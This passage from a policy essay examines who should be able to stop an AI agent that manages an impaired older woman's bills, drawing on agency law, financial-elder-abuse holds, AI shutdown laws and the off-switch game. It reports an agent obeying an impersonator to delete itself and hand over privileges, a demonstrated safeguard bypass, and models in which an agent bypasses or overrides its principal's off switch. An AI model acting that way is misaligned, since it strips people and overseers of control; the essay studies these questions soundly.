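$H$ is the hardest number to estimate because it depends mostly on a rare event that nobody has good data about. Suppose the harm would be 20 in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred, and about 8,000 in the remaining one, where the agent empties her savings. The average is still about 100, so the threshold is still 30%. But someone who had seen only the ordinary cases would put $H$ at 20 and conclude that no evidence could justify a stop.

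An average also doesn't show whether the harm can be repaired. A duplicate heating payment can be refunded, but an operation Mrs A. would have refused can't be undone. Large financial losses late in life can be just as permanent. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Plans to Beef Up Fraud Rules* (2026) quotes the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms, as saying that Americans over 60 lost more than $4.8 billion to fraud in 2024 and that such losses are irreversible for older investors. The usual advice is to pause early because a pause keeps both options open, but for Mrs A. a pause may become permanent if she can no longer reconnect the agent to her bank.

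Both costs change with time. Suspending the agent for a day might do her no harm in June but could lose her a year's benefits in spring, if the form is due. Stopping a transfer of her savings is more urgent than stopping a leak of small payments, which can wait until Monday. Anyone who waits for better evidence therefore has to reconsider the decision the next day, with new values for $W$ and $H$.

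Rights should not be part of the calculation. If Mrs A. has capacity and wants to keep an agent that wastes a little of her money, that is her decision, just as she could keep a bad accountant. If she has refused a treatment, no saving elsewhere justifies leaving on an agent that is about to consent to it in her name. But almost any agent carries some small risk of violating a right, so a rule against any such risk would forbid almost all of them. A more workable rule forbids foreseeable violations and includes remote risks in the calculation.

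### The record of missed stops

Nobody has measured $H$ or $W$ for agents like Mrs A.'s. The nearest thing to a record of missed stops is Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms from AI of every kind, including self-driving cars and deepfakes. He used 80 of 1,480 incidents to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They recorded whether the AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez removed 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

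In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. An action counts as a stop only if it interrupts the harm. For example, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The incident counted as having no stop, although the mall took its robots out of service within days.

In most of the other 241 incidents, an institution stopped the system. Companies and other private bodies did so in 76 incidents, government agencies in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32. In one court case fairly close to Mrs A.'s concerns, an Australian court set aside a debt raised by the government's automated "robodebt" system, though the government had already stopped raising debts that way.

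Perez found that stopping the system was possible in principle in all 972 incidents. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped it and did not. In the other 632, either the legal or institutional authority to stop it or the technology to do so was missing.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
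| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

Mrs A.'s agent fits two categories in this table. It could do economic harm by reducing her bank balance, and for economic harms the authority was usually missing. It is also an agentic system, and for those the technology was usually missing. But the agentic row is weak evidence about her case, because 23 of its 30 technical gaps involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

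Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. Perez cannot tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

The machine coding deserves some trust, but more on some questions than others. The two models agreed on whether the AI was central in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on feasibility in 60%. These percentages overstate the models' reliability, because most answers were "no stop" and even two careless coders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For the three questions it was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Coders who gave random answers in the same proportions would have agreed on what stopped the system about 63% of the time, so 80% is a moderate result. Perez resolved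 disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, and settled those about agentic systems or physical harm himself. Two models can evidently make the same mistake, since he also re-read 24 incidents on which they had agreed, picked because they were difficult or serious, and changed the coding of five.

The 80% figure still seems fairly reliable for this database, since resolving the contested cases the other way would raise it to about 86%. The split between authority and technology is much less reliable. It has no agreement figure, and Perez's coding rules classified deepfakes and similar content as gaps in authority even though they also noted that reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible.

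This evidence does not show that people should stop AI systems far more often. The database collects harms, so a stop that prevented one is unlikely to appear in it. A false stop that left someone without her benefits might not appear either, because people would probably see it as an administrative failure. For the 340 stops that nobody used, the coding shows that somebody could have acted, but not whether acting would have done more harm than good.

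### Holds on an older person's money

Some responses are less drastic than stopping an agent but safer than leaving it alone. Suppose that removing the agent's power to pay causes Mrs A. a loss of 5 and halves the harm a bad agent could do. With $H = 100$, $W = 30$ and $p$ at 30%, leaving the agent on and stopping it both have an expected loss of 30, while narrowing its powers has an expected loss of $5 + 0.3 \times 50 = 20$. With these values of $H$ and $W$, narrowing is the best of the three for any $p$ between 10% and 50%. A short hold could do better still. If it causes a loss of 2 and lets investigators find out for certain whether the agent is harmful, they stop it only when it is, and the expected loss is $2 + 0.3 \times 30 = 11$. Real investigations are less conclusive, but a hold can still be worthwhile even if the findings are far from certain.

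Brokerage firms in the United States have been able to place a hold of this kind since 2018 when they suspect that another person is exploiting a customer. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* covers anyone aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. The firm may hold a securities transaction or a payment out of the account if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting such a customer, has tried to do so or will do so. Only supervisory, compliance or legal staff may place, extend or end a hold, and the firm's written procedures must identify them by title.

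The firm must start an internal review immediately. Within two business days, it must tell everyone authorised to trade on the account, and the customer's "trusted contact", about the hold and the reason for it, except anyone it cannot reach or suspects. The hold expires after 15 business days unless it is extended. The firm can add 10 business days if the review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state regulator, agency or court, for a total of 55 business days, or eleven weeks. A regulator or court can shorten or lengthen the hold at any point. The firm must keep records of the request, the grounds for the hold, the review and who authorised the hold.

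The rule permits holds but doesn't require them, so a firm that wrongly does nothing has not broken it. Firms that follow the rule get a safe harbour from certain other FINRA rules.

FINRA reviewed its protections for older investors after two years and called them helpful and effective, based on feedback rather than a count of losses prevented. FINRA (2026) describes a later proposal, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on August 13, to raise the maximum hold from 55 business days to 145, in three extensions of 30 days each, where the authorities need more time. Another new rule would let firms delay a suspicious transaction for up to 10 business days for customers of any age. The American Securities Association, an industry group, had objected to an earlier version in March. InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* reports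 the group's worry that temporary holds would become de facto freezes. This complaint about false stops has some force when a hold can last 145 business days, or about 29 weeks.

Much of the rule would suit an AI agent. The hold applies only to a particular transaction, and the firm needs more support for its suspicion each time it extends the hold. Under a similar rule, a provider could not leave Mrs A.'s agent suspended indefinitely without further justification.

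The notice provisions would work less well. Mrs A. has no relatives and may have no trusted contact, so the warning might go only to her. An agent that reads her email would also see the notice about itself, and it could see even a paper letter through its camera. The timing also needs to change, because an investor can often wait three weeks for a withdrawal, but a landlord may not wait that long for the rent. If a hold expires before anyone has reached a conclusion, it would make sense to let the rent go through but keep blocking a payment to an unknown company.

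### When the principal is in crisis

Conversation alone can lead to physical harm. Perez found the technology for a stop missing in 51 physical-harm incidents, 18 of which involved chatbots and other conversational systems, mostly through self-harm or medical advice. If a provider detects talk of suicide and ends the conversation because that seems safest, the sudden silence could itself harm the user, who may have nobody else to talk to at that hour. $W$ may therefore be highest when the provider is most worried about $H$.

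If the agent has been encouraging her despair, the provider has to stop those answers at once, and could replace them with a simple crisis script and a connection to a person. If the agent has only been listening, her distress is not evidence that the agent is causing harm.

Any automatic rule for stopping an agent would affect many people. eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, talk to it about suicide each week.

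Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a feature that lets two of its models end conversations in extreme cases of persistent abuse. The company developed it mainly in case the models themselves have a welfare to protect. As of August 2025, Claude could use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation had failed, or when the user asked. Anthropic directed Claude not to use it when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After Claude ended a conversation, the user could immediately open a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

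When users may be suicidal, Anthropic keeps the conversation open and directs them to human help. A classifier scans chats on Claude.ai for signs of risk and triggers a banner with helplines. According to Anthropic's written protocol, Claude is designed to stay supportive while encouraging people to seek human support. In Anthropic's own tests of its late-2025 models, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.1, were 97.2% and 56%. The figures for longer conversations are the relevant ones for an agent in someone's home, because almost all of its conversations are long.

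Common Sense Media (2026), a US group that reviews technology for families, found that Claude kept offering crisis resources even when testers pushed back or changed the subject. But the group also concluded that Claude often misjudges whether to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere, and advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support.

OpenAI has moved towards alerting another person when a user may be in crisis. In September 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that ChatGPT directed suicidal users to hotlines and that OpenAI, citing privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in May that adults could name a friend, relative or caregiver for the company to alert. Software flags the conversation, and trained staff review it before the company alerts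 the contact. heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* adds that OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour, that the alert contains no transcript, and that users can remove their contact at any time. A week later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described updates meant to detect risk that emerges gradually.

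All these measures were designed for chatbots and assume that the user has a screen or a friend who can be contacted. If Mrs A. tells her speaker at three in the morning that she would rather not wake up, she won't see a banner, and there may be no contact to alert. Her agent would itself have to keep talking to her and call a crisis line. Meanwhile, the provider could hold unusual payments and any change to her treatment wishes until a person has spoken to her, while still letting her rent go out.

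## Who may stop the agent

When a provider pauses Mrs A.'s payments, or decides to let them continue, it is making a decision about someone else's money and home. Mrs A. herself, a relative or guardian, and the state could also claim the power to make that decision. Most of the relevant law concerns human representatives or AI services in general, so applying it to an agent like hers takes some argument.

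### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that a stop button is only a device, and that stopping depends on the rules and institutions around it. He asks four questions about any stop: what it can reach, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator. The button halts the steps, anyone may press it, the danger is visible, and a passer-by knows enough to act. At a chemical plant, a sudden halt can cause a toxic release, so only trained operators may shut it down, in a set order. On a railway, any passenger can raise the alarm, but drivers and controllers have to check it and keep the other trains clear.

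It is much less clear who can stop an AI agent. Perez lists six places where somebody could interrupt one: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies usually control these, and stopping one can leave the others running. Mrs A. controls none of them. If she unplugs her kitchen speaker, she can no longer talk to the agent, but its program keeps paying bills from a server somewhere else.

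Knowledge is just as scattered, and the party best able to stop the agent may know the least about Mrs A. The provider might see in its logs that the agent has paid a company it had not paid before, but only Mrs A., or someone who knows her, could say that this is the window cleaner she has used for ten years.

### The principal's power to revoke

Agency law governs people who act for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a standard summary of the American rules, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on her behalf and under her control. The principal can end the agent's authority at any time by telling the agent so, whatever their contract says, with narrow exceptions such as a power that a borrower grants to secure a debt. So if Mrs A.'s provider were a human agent, a twelve-month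 subscription would not entitle it to keep acting for her, though she might still owe the fee.

Telling the agent may not be enough. Under the same rules, an outsider such as a bank can keep relying on the agent's "apparent authority" as long as it can reasonably believe the appointment continues. Under a Maine statute, *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (Maine Legislature), the end of an agent's authority has no effect without actual knowledge of it. Ohio's version, *termination of power of attorney or agents authority* (Trellis), protects an agent or anyone else who acts in good faith before learning of it. If Mrs A. dismissed a human agent on Monday and her bank, unaware of this, honoured his instruction on Tuesday, she might be bound by it, so whoever handles the dismissal has to tell the bank as well.

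Software does not fit these rules exactly, because an agent in law is a person who consents to the role and owes duties. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, therefore argue against applying agency law to AI agents directly. They treat it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for technical ways to do both. One is the API, through which one company's software deals with another's. A bank's API can refuse an AI agent's next request, whereas a human agent who ignores his dismissal may face a lawsuit months later. On this approach, the principal's right to revoke becomes a design requirement, so Mrs A. needs one simple way to withdraw every permission, and the provider's terms of service must not be able to take it away.

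Mrs A. should be able to stop the agent because she lives with the results. The main danger is that someone else will use this power in her name. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger only changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent followed his orders to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A thief could stop Mrs A.'s agent by imitating her voice or by persuading her to give the order herself.

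A provider could guard against this by suspending payments as soon as she asks, provided that it keeps the permissions needed to restart them, and confirming the request with her by another route before it deletes anything. The confirmation establishes who gave the order, but not whether her judgement was impaired at the time, which is a harder problem.

### When the principal loses capacity

For most of the history of agency law, an agent's authority ended when the principal lost mental capacity. Meiklejohn (1986), in *Incompetent Principals, Competent Third Parties, and the Law of Agency*, explains the traditional theory that an agent's authority rests on the principal's ability to understand what the agent does and to approve or disapprove of it, so the authority should end when she loses that ability. Mukatis (1983), in *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*,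 quotes an earlier Restatement under which incapacity had, while it lasted, the same effect on the agent's authority as death. Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023) still lists the principal's "incapacity to contract" alongside revocation and death.

Under the American Law Institute's 2006 version, which is less strict, loss of capacity ends the agent's authority only for acts the principal can no longer do herself, and only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found her to lack capacity. If an infection confused Mrs A. for a fortnight, a human agent would keep the authority to act for her.

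Courts had already been softening the old rule when asked to undo past transactions. Meiklejohn describes the case of Lionel Campbell, who gave his son a full power of attorney (a document that appoints someone to act) in 1965. On December 9, 1976, Campbell had a cerebral haemorrhage and became incompetent. The next day his son used Campbell's money to buy a Treasury bond with a face value of $200,000, for about $155,000 by Meiklejohn's calculation. Campbell died within the month. An estate could use such a bond at face value to pay federal estate tax, but the government refused to accept this one on those terms, arguing that the son's authority had ended when his father lost capacity. The court ruled for the estate and stressed that the son could not have known how long the incapacity would last.

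Courts were much stricter about letting an agent continue to act. Meiklejohn found that they refused to let an agent go on representing an incompetent principal whenever they had to decide the question. In a California case from 1934, a man of 87 had authorised his son to run his business until the final distribution of his estate, and then became incompetent. The court upheld an order that barred the son from interfering with his father's property.

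State legislatures reversed the rule by creating durable powers of attorney, which either continue after the principal loses capacity or take effect when she does. According to Meiklejohn, guardianship was widely seen at the time as "unduly humiliating, expensive, and cumbersome". By 1986 nearly every state had such a statute. The principal must put the power in writing, with words showing that she intends it to last after she loses capacity. The drafters of a model law called the durable power "a form of senility insurance" for people who could not use a trust.

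Neither rule suits Mrs A.'s agent as it stands. The old rule would stop her heating payments just when she could no longer make them herself. But the worry behind it is sound, since an agent that nobody can supervise may go wrong for years. A durable power would keep the payments going, but it provides no supervisor, and an AI agent can't be sued as a human holder can.

Following the 2006 Restatement and deciding act by act would make more sense. The routine tasks that Mrs A. set up while she had capacity, such as the rent and the benefits form, could continue by default with the same payees and limits. The tight limits keep the possible harm low, and she could lose the flat if the tasks lapsed. Anything new, such as selling an investment or agreeing to an operation, would need a durable written power that names a person or office able to stop the agent. If she never signed one, the agent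 should keep paying her rent but have no say over the operation.

It is difficult to decide what should count as notice of the principal's incapacity. A human agent usually learns of it from a doctor, a court or a visit. An AI agent talks to the principal every day, and its logs may contain evidence of her decline months before any diagnosis. If those logs counted as notice, the provider would have a good reason not to look at them. A review on a fixed date each year would remove that incentive, because it would happen regardless of what was in the logs.

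### Article 12 of the disability convention

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and obliges states to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. Read that way, Mrs A.'s dementia is a reason to help her instruct her agent, and the common-law rule that ended an agent's authority looks like a penalty for her illness. In 2014 the UN committee that interprets the convention went further and called on states to replace arrangements that let someone else decide for a person with ones that support the person's own decisions. Support cannot help an unconscious person decide, so in such cases the committee asks for the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences.

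The article also requires safeguards for any measure that relates to the exercise of legal capacity. The measure must respect the person's rights, will and preferences and be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. It must fit her circumstances and last for the shortest time possible, and an independent authority or court must review it regularly.

These safeguards suit a cutoff, because stopping an agent against its principal's wishes overrides her choice about how to run her affairs. Someone would have to ask Mrs A. first, even if she could answer only in part. A company that earns money from the agent, or from replacing it, could not decide alone. If the fault lay in the payments, the cutoff would have to stop only those and keep the reminders running, and it would expire unless somebody renewed it. The safeguards should also cover leaving the agent on, because an agent that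 acts for her without review may override her wishes just as much.

The convention binds the states that have ratified it, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. A provider would owe Mrs A. these protections only if national law or its own contract with her required them.

### A relative or guardian

*Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025) examined how older people and their families would feel about an agent like this. The study, led from Carnegie Mellon University, had 34 participants: 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy, and nine pairs made up of an older adult with memory problems and a family caregiver. Most came through senior centres in low-income neighbourhoods. A researcher read them illustrated stories about a "bot" and asked whether it had done the right thing. The stories used the word "bot" because people with memory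 problems had reacted badly to "AI" and "agent" in pilot sessions. In one story, the bot tells a woman that she has been giving her niece unusually large sums. In another, a man who has wandered off before tries to leave his house, and the bot locks the door and alerts his wife.

The groups differed on who should control the agent. Healthy older adults wanted to control it themselves and have it work quietly in the background. A 71-year-old man said it "can only do what you tell 'em". People with memory problems wanted the agent to take a more active part and to speak up for them as they became less able to do so themselves. A 70-year-old woman wanted it written into her legal papers, which she compared to making a will while she still had her faculties. Caregivers felt responsible for what happened and generally wanted to make the final decision, although one thought a good enough system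 should share in the decisions.

The study is small, and nobody in it had lived with such an agent. The stories were about how a bot should behave, so they bear only indirectly on who should be able to switch it off. Participants chose their own groups, and the groups overlap. Seven of the 16 "healthy" participants and five of the nine caregivers reported memory problems in the questionnaire. This matters for any plan to give a caregiver the power to stop an agent, because the caregiver may be losing capacity too.

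The disagreement between older people and caregivers seems likely to arise outside the study as well. One participant had a friend whose son and lawyer had changed her will without asking her. The friend did not dare to hire another lawyer because she feared losing her son's love. The participant thought the family would find it harder to accuse a bot of ulterior motives. The provider of a commercial bot may well have such motives, but the participant's view explains why someone would want an advocate that her family cannot simply switch off.

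The case for letting a relative stop the agent is that the relative is there in person. A daughter who visits will notice a cold kitchen that no log records. But families also ignore problems. One participant's mother-in-law, aged 92, had knocked off about four wing mirrors and still wouldn't stop driving, and her children apparently said nothing. She stopped only when a mechanic told her that he could not pass her car for inspection.

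A relative with something to hide is a greater risk than one who ignores a problem. If the niece in the story could stop the agent, she could remove the only witness to the money she was getting. Her aunt might also agree to stop it, to avoid a quarrel.

Industrial safety law suggests how to use what relatives know without giving them the final decision. Perez recounts that a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, led the state to guarantee every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, while only the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. Similarly, any relative, neighbour or care worker could report a concern about an agent and obtain a few days' hold on unusual payments. Someone with nothing to gain would decide on any longer hold, and the person who reported the concern could not delete the agent's records or end its appointment.

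A court-appointed guardian could have wider powers, including termination, because a court can demand an account of how the guardian used them. This safeguard depends on how closely the court checks. A guardian who takes a fee for managing the money has a reason to get rid of a cheap agent that does the same work, so termination should require the court's approval in advance.

Mrs A. has no relatives, so a neighbour might have to raise the alarm, and the neighbour would need to know that this is allowed. There is some evidence, though only from one rescue, that telling people helps. After the death on the Boston-area escalator, the transit authority ran an inexpensive campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second rider, and this time somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

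### The provider and the companies it deals with

The provider should be able to stop the agent without waiting for a court, because nobody else can act as fast. If an attacker takes over Mrs A.'s agent at night, the provider may be the only party available to respond, and it can see whether the same thing is happening in many other homes.

The provider may also withdraw. Under agency law, a human agent can resign at any time, even if they agreed otherwise, and the resignation takes effect once the principal has notice of it. An organisation's authority as an agent normally ends when it begins closing down. These rules suit a principal who can read the notice and find another agent. A provider could comply by sending Mrs A. a message she does not understand, or by sending it to an inbox that only the agent reads. For a principal without capacity, notice should count only when it reaches somebody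 who can act on it.

Banks, energy suppliers and other companies can also stop an automated agent by refusing to let it into a customer's account. Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *Delegation Rights* that such a refusal can protect customers from fraud or protect the company's business model from the agent. Mrs A.'s energy supplier might sincerely fear stolen passwords, but it might also prefer that its customers not have software that compares tariffs.

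Zhang and Xu use an economic model of a user, an agent provider and a platform (the company that runs the account) to compare three ways of settling who decides whether the agent has access. If the platform decides, the user and the provider put too little time and money into making the agent work, because they foresee that the platform could then threaten to lock it out. If the user decides, the provider invests too little in safety, because some of the damage from a careless agent falls on other people. Under the third arrangement, "certified delegation", an agent gets protected access if it meets checkable standards, which cover such things as the user's authorisation, her ability to revoke it, and records that an auditor can inspect. The platform may still refuse an agent that fails them.

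The paper's simulations favour certification, but they use assumed values and do not estimate any real dispute. The general idea still seems right for dependent users, and the model probably understates their case because it counts the loss from a refusal mainly as wasted investment, whereas Mrs A. could lose her heating. A supplier that wants to shut out her agent should have to show which standard the agent failed, and should keep accepting the existing payments in the meantime.

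The provider's power needs a similar check. The provider could be free to suspend an agent at once, as long as it records the reason, tells someone who can act for the principal, and submits to an outside reviewer who can order the agent restored. Company policies do not currently provide for this. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover delaying development or withholding a release, but not halting a model already in use. Microsoft comes closer in its 2022 Responsible AI Standard, which asks developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long that would take, but does not require them to build the means to do it.

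### The state, and the withdrawal of June 2026

A government can act against a provider that refuses to stop a harmful agent, and it has no subscription revenue to lose. But it can also stop far more than the harmful agent. In the clearest example so far, a US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone because the company could not sort its users by nationality.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies in a programme run with the government. Claude Fable 5, with safety filters, went to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

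The government said it issued the directive because someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. It disclosed no specific national-security finding and has not published the directive. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

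On June 26, reports appeared that the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method, regained permission on June 30, and redeployed Fable worldwide on July 1.

Anthropic plainly had the technical means to stop the models. Perez's questions help show that the two sides disagreed about who should have the authority to do so and what evidence should be enough. He thinks the central question is his fourth, who should have the last word on whether the model was safe. He gives some credit to how the dispute ended, because the models returned step by step once there was evidence that Anthropic had fixed a particular fault.

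Fable had been public for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on it. More people would probably depend on a model that had run household agents for two years, and an order against it could leave their rent unpaid. Ninety minutes is too short to find someone else to pay it, and a 19-day outage could easily include the first of the month. Later in June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though under protest. Delaying a new model costs the company money, but it doesn't cut off existing users.

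Older safety laws in the United States limit regulators' power to stop dangerous activities. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue an order itself when going to court is impracticable, but the order lasts at most sixty days. A stop order against an AI service could follow the Clean Air Act model, taking effect at once, stating its grounds, and lapsing unless a court extended it. The law could also require the agency to let existing rent and heating payments continue, unless those payments were the danger.

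### Laws on stopping AI

Perez found binding rules on stopping in seven AI instruments, but only three of them apply to a system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on digital services, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The others apply to a service or its use. These are the main provisions, from the texts that Perez reproduces or summarises.

| Provision | Who acts | On what grounds | What stops |
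|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The provider builds in a stop; the person assigned to oversee the system can use it | Not specified | A high-risk system, which must halt "in a safe state" |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer, who must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities | Reason to consider that normal use may present a risk | Use of the high-risk system |
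| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60(3) | The head of any central government agency asks; the company must comply unless it has good cause not to | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The technology and the services it provides |
| Korea, AI Framework Act, Article 40(3) | The Minister of Science and ICT | A breach of the Act, established by an investigation | The breach, which may mean the service |
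| China, 2026 measures on human-like AI, Article 24 | The provider, which must keep the records | A major security threat | Some functions or the whole service |
| China, 2026 measures, Article 30 | Regulators | A violation that is serious or that the provider refuses to correct | The service |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers and providers, or state agencies when necessary | A serious incident | The system, by suspension or recall |

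The European provisions might not help Mrs A at all. They apply to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent that pays bills is not clearly one. The duty to suspend falls on the deployer, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A care company that ran the agent for her could have the duty, but if she set it up herself, there may be no deployer at all. European authorities can order companies to withdraw or disable dangerous systems, but the Act gives them no power over the stop button.

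Korea's emergency shutdown power covers danger to life and body, so it would not apply to an agent that was draining a vulnerable person's savings. A provider might invoke the exception for good cause by arguing that an immediate shutdown would itself endanger some users, though the law does not specify whether that counts as good cause. Perez doubts that the shutdown power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated body to run it.

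China's measures, in force since July 15, 2026, focus more on the user. They require providers to notify users before a service ends, to set security requirements in advance for ending it, and to stop promptly when a user asks to leave. The duty to give notice would fit a closure like Soulmate's but fits a case like Replika's less well, because the company there removed one feature and kept the service running.

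In the United States, twelve states have passed thirteen statutes on companion chatbots. The operator must disclose that the user is talking to a machine and must refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. None of the statutes requires the operator to end the conversation. A California bill that did not become law, the PAUSE Act, would have required the chatbot to stop producing conversation after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed what the user said. This would have left a distressed user without the chatbot's conversation during the review.

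No American AI law yet gives an authority the power to halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, would create that power. Developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off access, suspend particular patterns of use, and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined kind of incident. The bill had gone to a subcommittee and was not law when Perez published the current version of his article on October 4.

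An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. A few thousand missed rent payments would hardly count as such a disruption. The Kill Switch Act would require preserving the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry (technical data about how it ran), both of which investigators would need. But somebody would need Mrs A.'s list of payees and her record of treatment wishes to keep her housed and treated as she wished, and the provider may hold the only copies.

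## The principal's own off switch when judgement is impaired

When Mrs A. tells her agent to stop, the provider can check that the order came from her. It is harder to tell whether she understood what she was giving up. If she did not, obeying her might mean she loses the flat, but disobeying her would leave her living with a machine she cannot turn off. No study seems to have examined this choice in agents that serve people with dementia. The arguments below come from mathematical models of much simpler agents, from philosophy, and from how doctors and courts treat patients.

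### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that could disable its own off switch would have a reason to leave it working. The agent aims to do what is best for its human and is considering one action, such as moving Mrs A. to a cheaper energy tariff. The action has some value $U$ to her, which is positive if it would leave her better off and negative if it would leave her worse off. She knows $U$ but cannot write it down for the agent, which has only a probability for each value $U$ might take.

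The agent can act at once and bypass the principal, which yields $U$. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can tell her what it proposes and wait for her to either let it go ahead or press the switch.

If she is rational, she lets the action go ahead only when $U$ is positive. Waiting therefore yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 when it is not, which is $\max(U,0)$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, this is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0, so the same is true on average:

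$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The right-hand side is the value of the better option between acting and stopping without asking her. Waiting is strictly better than both if the agent thinks the action might help her but might also harm her. It improves on acting by avoiding the harm she would prevent, and on stopping by keeping the benefit she would allow.

This gain comes entirely from what Mrs A's decision reveals about $U$. Lightning could also switch the agent off, but it would do so whether the agent's action was good or bad, so the agent would gain nothing by staying exposed to it. The result also holds only if the agent is already trying to do what is best for Mrs A, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. An agent that was trying to earn the provider's commission would not have this reason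 to wait for her.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose that $U$ is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting is then worth $7 - 3 = 4$ on average, and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 7. Now let Mrs A. choose wrongly with probability $e$. A good action goes ahead with probability $1-e$ and a harmful one with probability $e$, so deferring is worth

$$0.7 \times 10\,(1-e) \;-\; 0.3 \times 10\,e \;=\; 7 - 10e.$$

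This is more than 4 only if $e$ is below 0.3.

| Her error rate $e$ | Value of deferring (acting is worth 4) | Chance that the action is harmful, once she has stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 100% |
| 10% | 6 | 79% |
| 30% | 4 | 50% |
| 40% | 3 | 39% |
| 50% | 2 | 30% |

As the last column shows, if she errs more than 30% of the time, the action is still more likely to be good than harmful after she objects, so an agent that only maximises expected value would carry on. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, this threshold is the agent's own chance of being wrong. An agent that is 95% sure it is right would therefore defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

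Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence in their example of a driverless car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, but that the same argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Mrs A. fits neither case, because her judgement is sound only on some days and some subjects. An agent built this way would treat her like the toddler whenever its estimate of $e$ passed the threshold. She is also among the people least able to find another way to stop it.

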